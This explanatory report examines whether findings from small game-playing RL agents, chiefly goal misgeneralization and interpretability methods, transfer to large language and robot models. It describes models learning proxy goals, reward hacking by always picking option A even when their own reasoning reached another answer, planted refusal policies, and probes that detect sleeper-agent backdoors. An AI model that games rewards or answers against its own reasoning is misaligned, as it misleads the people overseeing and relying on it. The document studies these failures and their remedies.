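# How well findings from small game-playing agents have transferred to large foundation models

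## Small game agents, foundation models and what it means for a finding to transfer

A small game agent is a neural network, usually with at most a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that learns from scratch to play one game or one family of games. A foundation model is a far larger network that developers first train on a broad range of text, and often images, and then adapt to many tasks. The main examples are the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. Researchers who worry about large systems have often experimented on small ones, because a small agent trains in about a day and the experimenter controls its whole environment. Whether the results also hold for foundation models may vary from one finding to the next.

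This report considers four findings. An agent may keep its skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Single neurons may respond to several unrelated things. A network may plan internally, representing future moves that influence its current one. Saliency maps, which are heatmaps that score how much each part of an input matters to the output, may mislead people about why a network acted as it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces saliency maps and the study of what neurons represent largely to image-recognition networks, so not all four findings began in games.

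### Learning from reward

Game agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the game returns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. For example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

At each step the agent receives an observation, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and picks one of 15 actions. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else earns 0. The network has no memory, so it picks each action from the current image alone. Its policy assigns a probability to every action given the observation. Its value estimate predicts how much reward is still to come, with later reward counting for slightly less. At the discount of 0.999 per step that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin 100 steps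 away counts for about 9.

The actor, which produces the policy, and the critic, which produces the value estimate, are two outputs of one network. They share a stack of convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. Suppose the agent stands at the edge of a chasm and the critic's estimate is 6. If the agent jumps and reaches the coin 30 steps later, for a discounted reward of 9.7, the jump has an advantage of 3.7, the amount by which the result beat the estimate. If the agent falls in and gets no reward, the advantage is −6. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

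A lucky batch of games could push the policy too far in one go. To prevent this, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed the method that most of these agents use, PPO for short. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A for the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

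where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If the jump had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.60. That removes the incentive to go further without forbidding it: *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating the clip as a hard limit or a safety guarantee.

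The full objective also subtracts the critic's squared prediction error and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. The actor and critic therefore train together through the layers they share, but the objective doesn't force them to rely on the same things in the image, and they didn't in CoinRun. A run of 200 million steps took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so researchers can repeat it many times with one thing changed.

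### The games

Atari console games are the older standard. Researchers run them through the Arcade Learning Environment, and Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on 49 of them. An agent keeps meeting nearly the same screens, so a high score may reflect memorized moves. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) showed how severe this problem can be by training agents on levels in one fixed order. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was made random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

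Those experiments used Procgen, a suite of 16 games by Cobbe and colleagues in which an algorithm generates an almost endless supply of new levels. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and must get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes ranging from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Adding training levels didn't help much until there were many of them, and agents needed as many as 10,000 to play unfamiliar levels about as well as familiar ones.

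Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that researchers use to study planning because one wrong push can make it unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a version in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Gridworlds are simpler environments in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a board of squares. Langosco and colleagues used a 20-by-20 gridworld, which was small enough for them to calculate how well each possible goal explained the path an agent took.

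### How a foundation model differs

Foundation models usually learn from reward only late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens: about 60% web data, 20% mathematics, 7% Wikipedia, and smaller shares of scientific papers and programmers' questions and answers. At a larger scale, *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) pretrained a 69-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, and then a second model of the same size for comparison.

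The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers show the model instructions paired with good responses. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) scored the model's predictions only on the response tokens, so that it learned to answer instructions rather than reproduce them. Reinforcement learning follows. It works on the same principle as in CoinRun, except that an action is now a token or a tool call, and the reward may come from testing the finished work or judging the answer.

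The stages vary between models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a long sequence for a 16-billion-parameter model, including extra rounds of pretraining and, before reinforcement learning, preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built from an existing model, Kimi K2.5. Its developers continued pretraining on mostly code, added a short supervised phase, and then trained the model as an agent by reinforcement learning.

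Findings from small agents could fail to transfer for several reasons, the most obvious being size. A model with 69 billion parameters is more than ten thousand times larger than an agent with a few million. Size made a difference even within Procgen. When Cobbe and colleagues made their network four times wider, which multiplies the parameters by about sixteen, agents learned faster and did better on new levels, while a smaller, more basic design almost completely failed to train. So a fault in a small agent may be due to its small size.

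Architecture matters for a more practical reason, because it affects how easily researchers can find information inside a network. The Sokoban network has internal layers with the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, so a researcher studying one square can look at the matching position in those layers. Foundation models are mostly transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention, a mechanism that weighs the other tokens in the text. Language models have no comparable layout to guide the search.

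Foundation models also start with more prior knowledge than small agents. A CoinRun agent starts from random weights, and only the reward indicates that the coin is the goal. A foundation model has learned from a great deal of text about coins, games and people's purposes before it receives its first reward, and its user can simply write "get the coin". That background might resolve an ambiguity that a small agent resolves wrongly. It might also lead the model to make wrong assumptions, and the model can misread a written instruction, which is an error that a CoinRun agent cannot make.

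Even between language models, it is hard to know whether a finding will transfer. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists size, architecture, training data and initial parameters among the factors that shape a model's mechanisms, and argues that the field lacks clear principles for telling when a mechanism in one model will appear in another.

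### Reading a network and changing it

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from inside the networks. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether their Sokoban network represents, for each square, whether and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). For each of these five answers, the probe multiplies a layer's 32 activations at that square by a set of weights and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights, the probe can't memorize much. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board. If those had done equally well, the original probes might have been computing the answer themselves instead of reading it from the network.

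A probe that passes such checks still shows only that the information is present. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and let a model give the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers "0", yet adding 2 to the second score always gives the correct answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites similar results in real language models, where probes recovered the right answer from models that had produced a false one.

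Probes can mislead in other ways. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) described how a flexible probe can memorize its training examples. Some researchers therefore also train the probe on random labels and count only how much better it does on the real ones. Belinkov also reported an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a certain property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from those models.

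To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers intervene: they change something and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. They may change the input, for instance by moving the coin, or they may change the activations directly. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do the latter. One removes the information. If h is the list of activations and w the direction that the probe found, the network continues with

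h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which has no component left along w. Activation patching instead copies part of the activations from a run in which the property holds into a run in which it does not. Steering adds a multiple of some direction and looks for a shift in behaviour.

Such tests have had mixed results, and Belinkov contrasts two of them on language models. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations that carry grammatical number, and the model did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, so it was evidently using the information the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech and found that losing a property could do little damage to the model's predictions, even when probes read that property very accurately.

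Interventions are not conclusive either. If removing information from a model doesn't change its behaviour, the model may have relied on a second copy. If steering works, the added direction may have altered several features at once, and steering with it may not work on another task or model.

Decoding information from a model is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models with a planted trigger that sets off bad behaviour. A linear probe gave a triggered input a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can be used for detection without evidence that the model uses the decoded information, but explaining the model's behaviour requires that evidence. Whether a method transfers therefore depends on what people want to use it for.

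### Four kinds of transfer, four verdicts

The question of transfer breaks into four:

- Phenomenon: does the behaviour or property occur in a foundation model at all?
- Mechanism: if it occurs, does it work the same way inside?
- Method: does the tool that worked on the small network still give correct answers on the large one?
- Remedy: does the fix still work?

Each finding gets one of four verdicts. "Replicated" means somebody ran a suitable test on a foundation model and got substantially the same result. "Changed" means the result is recognizable but differs in form, strength or conditions. "Failed" means a test capable of detecting the result did not detect it. "Untested" means either that nobody has looked or that the experiments would have come out the same whether or not the finding held.

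In an invented example, a small maze agent stops whenever two doors have the same colour. Using a probe for door colour, its developers find a neuron that compares the doors, and the agent keeps moving when they silence it. They also find that adding mazes with matching doors to the training set fixes the fault. A language model given text descriptions of the same mazes also stops at matching doors, so the phenomenon replicates. Patching traces the behaviour to many components across several layers rather than a single neuron, so the mechanism is different. The probe still reads door colour accurately, but erasing what it reads doesn't affect the stopping, so the method fails to locate the cause. The remedy is untested because nobody has retrained the language model on matching doors. It could still work, since it doesn't depend on knowing which neuron is at fault.

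## Agents that learn the wrong goal in CoinRun and mazes

When conditions change, game agents usually fail through incompetence, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy. Langosco and colleagues set out to cause goal misgeneralization instead, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, and they succeeded in four games. The reward was correct in all four, so these were not cases of reward hacking. A reward hacker scores well by doing something nobody wanted, whereas these agents scored badly on the reward that had trained them. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm because its skills help it reach that goal.

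### Four games that left the goal open

In the CoinRun experiment, the coin stood against a wall at the right-hand end of every training level, so going right and going for the coin earned the same reward. After training an agent on 100,000 such levels, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The team also measured how often a player would hit an invisible coin by accident. The agent hit the real coin somewhat more often than that, so it wasn't wholly indifferent to the coin.

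The first maze experiment had the same structure. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when it was later placed somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time, so it couldn't rely on position. In the test, it could go to either a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the only path to the gem passed through the line. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer intended, because the agent had been rewarded for reaching something both yellow and line-shaped, with no indication of which property mattered.

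Keys and Chests is a maze in which opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while collecting a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Even in training, collecting keys had not been a perfect proxy for opening chests.

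### The actor and the critic disagreed

An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun network's two outputs separately.

They first examined the critic, which predicts reward, on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. An attribution map of the critic also highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

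They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor, which chooses the moves, had sought the positions the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. So instead of learning "get the coin", the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall".

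The policy and the critic can disagree because the agent uses the critic only in training, and no training episode continued past the wall to expose the difference. A researcher who tried to read the agent's goal from its internals, but looked only at the critic, would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't matter and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

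"Competent but misdirected" is a judgement about behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make it exact. Take a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. It might come from an agent, meaning something that pursues a goal R, or from a device, meaning something that follows a fixed rule d for reacting to what it observes. Averaging over all candidate goals and all candidate rules gives two probabilities:

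p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight of each goal or rule. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives the likely goals, since the probability of a goal R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

They tried this on their gridworld, where a goal is a square to reach. They generated trajectories from fixed rules instead of training agents. The misgeneralizing trajectories take the shortest path to where the goal used to be. The incapable trajectories imitate an agent that has memorized a single route. They wander at random for up to 50 steps and follow the route only if they cross it.

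For the misgeneralizing trajectory, the negative logarithms of p_agt and p_dev are 14.1 and 30. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that an agent produced it is

p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^−(30 − 14.1)) ≈ 0.9999999

For the incapable trajectory, the figures are 72 and 69, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. Langosco and colleagues give 0.0674, which implies a gap of about 2.6 between the logarithms instead of 3. Rounding both figures to whole numbers could explain the difference. The definition classifies both cases correctly with either value.

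It is much less useful outside a gridworld. Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In the four games, they showed only that a plausible proxy goal existed. The problem is worse for a language model, because nobody can list every goal it might be pursuing.

### When a proxy wins, and what a few random coins did

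An agent can misgeneralize in this way only if two conditions hold. First, training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new environment, because otherwise the agent memorizes moves and fails when the environment changes. Second, some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet in realistic tasks, but the agent might still learn the intended goal.

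Which goal an agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, meaning their tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

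The obvious remedy is to break the link between the coin and its usual position during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) made the agent much better at pursuing the coin, and more randomization helped further.

The wrong goal was harder to correct in the cheese maze. The team placed the cheese at varying positions within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The comparison with CoinRun is loose because the games differ in other ways, but it suggests that training on a few levels that clearly contradict the proxy may be more effective than training on many that depart from it only slightly.

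A designer has to suspect that the coin's position is the problem before thinking to randomize it. The problem is easy to spot in a game built to have one flaw, but in a complicated environment the designer may not know which coincidences the agent is relying on.

### Searching for the levels that expose a proxy

A method that finds the revealing levels automatically would avoid this difficulty. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied one in theory and in experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. A maze is usually distinguishing unless the cheese is in the corner.

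Ordinary training maximizes the average return, the discounted total of reward, over a fixed mix of levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so assume it stops within ε of the best possible average. If α is no greater than ε, training can produce the agent with the wrong goal. If a share β of the levels it later meets is distinguishing, and it loses more than C in each by pursuing the proxy, its average return falls short of the best possible by more than βC. The theorem shows only that ordinary training permits this outcome, and whether it happens depends on inductive bias.

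The alternative replaces return with regret, the gap between what a policy π achieves in a level θ and what the best policy would achieve there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary choosing levels to maximize regret will keep choosing those.

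If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including whatever it meets after training. This proves the guarantee. If parts of the level are hidden, no single policy may be optimal in every level, and the guarantee weakens.

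Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three gridworlds modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish (with the dish as the proxy), and keys and chests. The adversary was a store that kept the 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret was highest and fed them back into training. One method, PLR⊥, kept only levels from the ordinary generator, while another, ACCEL, also made altered copies of them.

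Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods pursued the cheese correctly at 1%. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. In the dish game, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

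Computing exact regret, however, requires solving each level in advance. A more practical estimate treats the agent's best score so far in a level as the best possible score. In the key game, the agent rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate understates its regret, and ACCEL using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. No method could amplify levels that never appeared, unless ACCEL's edits could create them. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in rare and odd situations, where real reward functions may be least reliable.

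In the dish game, the agent's observation encoded the dish six times and the cheese only once, to bias the agent towards the proxy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. So the strength of the failure in that game, and to some extent the advantage of the remedy, came from this choice of encoding.

### How a colour channel can look like a preference

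In many trials, the agent may have chosen the yellow gem over the red line because the gem was the only object it could see. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent's choice is therefore weak evidence that networks in general favour colour over shape.

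They rebuilt the maze with a fixed 5-by-5 layout, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. A training run now took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility didn't fully explain the preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line.

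The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. It appears to prefer colour to shape because the gem is the only one of the two objects it can detect.

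The data partly support this account. Among agents trained on black backgrounds, preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected it to explain more. They also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible in only one grid, so chance should not have affected what the agents learned. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

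### Goals that survive later training

These agents all learned a single task, whereas foundation models go through several stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's goals when a second stage rewards something new.

Their agents, networks of 4.8 million parameters, navigated 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then retrained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which made 108 agents. They then tested each agent by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first. The test added one colour and two shapes, which gave 276 possible pairs of objects, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

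Training didn't specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how consistent the agents' choices were, not how well their preferences could be predicted from their training.

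For that harder task, Brown and Young devised a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. A list φ marks an object's colour and shape among ten possible features. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, and the agent reaches it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−v) when it is the only object there. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, captures how readily the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. Simulated training on a goal raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ, where τ is another fitted constant. If w starts at zero, any other object φ′ ends up with the value

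v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ)

In the fitted matrix, the relative influence of shape and colour varies with the training goal. After training on a red cross, a blue cross gets 63% of the goal's value and a red ring only 25%, so shape matters far more than colour. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond gets 42% and a red ring 47%, so colour matters slightly more. Averaged over all goals, shape had more influence than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature.

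To test the method more widely, they trained another 190 agents with an irrelevant object in the maze. Across all 298 agents, the method predicted the favourite from the training history alone in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% after they discarded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They had fitted the method to these same agents, but its error barely rose when they held back a quarter of the training histories.

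The two-stage agents kept their early goals. One that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. The simulation suggests that this happens because the second stage changes w only as far as the new goal requires and doesn't penalize the old goal.

Old values could also block new ones. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. Red already led it to the target, so it had little reason to learn the shape. A version of the method that left out the first stage got only 77.28% of pairs right. A version that included both stages but left out their order got 87.10%, so the order of training mattered much less than its content.

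### Why colour won in 2022 and shape in 2026

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to the biases of convolutional networks, which earlier research had found to classify objects more by shape than by colour. That can't be the full explanation, because the 2022 agent was convolutional too, though it had a different design and trained for 200 million steps instead of 3 million per stage.

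The objects differed more. In the largest 2022 mazes, they were only one to four pixels in size and had little recognizable shape, while in 2026 each filled a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The colours also differed. The 2022 test contrasted yellow with red, which share a colour channel, while the 2026 goals were red, blue or black. The maze walls were also black, so colour was a poor guide to a black goal, and agents with black goals relied on shape.

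The studies also used different shapes. The 2022 result rests on one line and one gem, whereas the 2026 result is an average raised by the cross. If Brown and Young had tested only red diamonds, they might have reported that agents prefer colour. None of the three studies changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Most likely, neither preference is general to networks, and neither supports a prediction about how a foundation model would choose. All of these set-ups do support the more basic result that a correct reward can leave the goal undecided, and that the agent then settles on one and pursues it competently.

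Which goal an agent learns can depend partly on luck. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and argue that their many overlapping training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is reasonable for the averages, but less so for individual agents. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, only one both played well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They point out that nobody could afford such an experiment on a frontier model, so an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if the model were retrained with a different seed.

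## Wrong goals learned from correct training signals in language models

A language model repeats the CoinRun failure only if its training signal was correct on the training data. A model that gives bad answers because its developer rewarded them has learned what it was trained to do. In many reports of misbehaving language models, the training signal was incorrect, or there isn't enough information to tell whether it was correct.

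*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offered a definition that suits language models better than Langosco and colleagues' earlier one, because it requires neither a reward nor a list of possible goals. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is capable of doing what its designers intended but its behaviour fits a different goal. A model has a capability if a little prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialized dataset) would bring it out.

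One example used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. This behaviour was consistent with the goal "ask at least one question, then answer".

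This first case in a language model was mild, because the examples didn't change Gopher's weights and the only harm was one silly question. Shah and colleagues also considered InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative regardless. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. Shah and colleagues didn't settle which explanation was right.

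### The right answer in position A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built the closest language-model counterpart to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer in position A in all 1,266 training questions. Solving the problem therefore earned the same reward as picking A, just as getting the coin had earned the same reward as running right in CoinRun. The test had 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

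The experiments used ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Control models were trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

Many of the models learned to pick A. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 94% of the time instead of 26%, and its accuracy was 31% instead of 82%. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it 99% of the time instead of 33%, and its accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing. The larger Qwen models mostly did not learn to pick A. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did.

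Some models could still do the mathematics. On one test question, Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right answer in its reasoning but selected a wrong option. Qwen2.5 3B did so on 19% of questions according to a strict check of the last number in its reasoning, and on 66% according to another language model. The control did so on 0% and 6%, respectively. The two measures are too far apart to give a reliable rate, but both were much higher than for the control.

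The order of training may have contributed. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before their reasoning. They reasoned first only in the third stage, and by then a model could already have learned to pick A.

Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. It fits Shah and colleagues' definition, at least for models that could still solve the problems, but it fits Langosco and colleagues' less well, because "always pick A" is a fixed rule of the kind they attribute to a device rather than an agent. The CoinRun agent needed its jumping skill to reach the wall, whereas picking A takes no skill, so the phenomenon has changed somewhat. The mechanism is untested, because GRPO trains no critic to compare with the policy and Mishra and colleagues studied only what the models wrote.

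The habit also spread to subjects such as biology and formal logic. On 50 questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B picked A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the control. The team also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and never when that was option B, so it had learned to prefer the option's position rather than killing itself.

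Mishra and colleagues tested whether the habit could be undone by training the models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Qwen2.5 3B recovered almost fully on the mathematics test, where the judge now found a mismatch between reasoning and answer in under 1% of cases. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not recover as fully. After two of its three training runs, it still picked A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects. It also still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. Llama 3.2 3B kept picking A on more than 70% of the questions in other subjects in two runs. A developer who retrains a model and then checks only the original task could miss that the habit persists elsewhere.

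### A failure built in beforehand

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, July 2026) reported a more dramatic result, but the researchers had deliberately trained the failure into the model. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of easy science questions, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

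The model then underwent reinforcement learning on label A only, with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy under B fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions.

A simplified model explains why. Suppose the language model follows policy i with probability w_i, and that this policy earns an average reward r_i on the training tasks. If each w_i depends on an adjustable score η_i through the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

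dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄), where r̄ = Σ_j w_j r_j

Under label A, Alice earns more than the average reward and Bob earns nothing, so Alice's probability approaches 1. Alice's refusals under label B also become more likely, because they are never rewarded or penalized.

The reward was correct wherever it applied, but the refusals came from earlier fine-tuning designed to produce them. The experiment therefore does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a failure. It shows that reinforcement learning can select a set of behaviours when it rewards only one of them. This matters more for foundation models than for a CoinRun agent, which has no previously learned behaviours to select.

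Barzdukas and colleagues also built a version with years instead of letters, in which each policy answers questions up to a cutoff year and refuses later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 fixed the refusals for each year in turn, but the model still refused all questions labelled 2027. Again, the researchers had planted a set of policies that all refused 2027.

### Coincidences that nobody planned

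Similar failures arise by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model whose training data is public. About 250 of the training examples correct a false assumption in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. These corrections are right, but the trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The questions in those examples always contained a mistake, and the model had apparently learned to reject questions of that form.

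Another coincidence is that 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the data come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formally worded requests with code that nobody had asked for.

Murray and colleagues found similar behaviour in commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The training data of such models is secret, so any explanation of this behaviour is a guess.

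They found these cases with an automated search called SURF. One language model writes prompts with certain features, another scores the replies, and the search favours the features that led to the worst replies. SURF resembles the adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to pick out revealing mazes, except that it doesn't retrain the model on what it finds. Of the 75 prompts from the search for unwarranted contradictions, 52% produced one in Haiku 4.5 and 9% in the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search selects for failures, these rates don't represent ordinary use.

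As in CoinRun, the training examples were correct, but more than one lesson could be learned from them. However, the learned behavior looks more like a misplaced habit than a goal, since a model has little opportunity to pursue a goal in a single reply.

### Robots that carry out the familiar task

Robot-control models are a better test because they must act skilfully over many steps. A vision-language-action model usually starts from a model pretrained on images and text. Developers then train it on demonstrations of a robot carrying out written instructions, using these correct demonstrations as the training signal instead of a reward.

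Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, put such models in familiar simulated scenes and gave them new instructions that were feasible there. The models mostly carried out the task they had learned for that scene:

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain this. In one group of tasks, when Fang and colleagues removed the object involved in the old task, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

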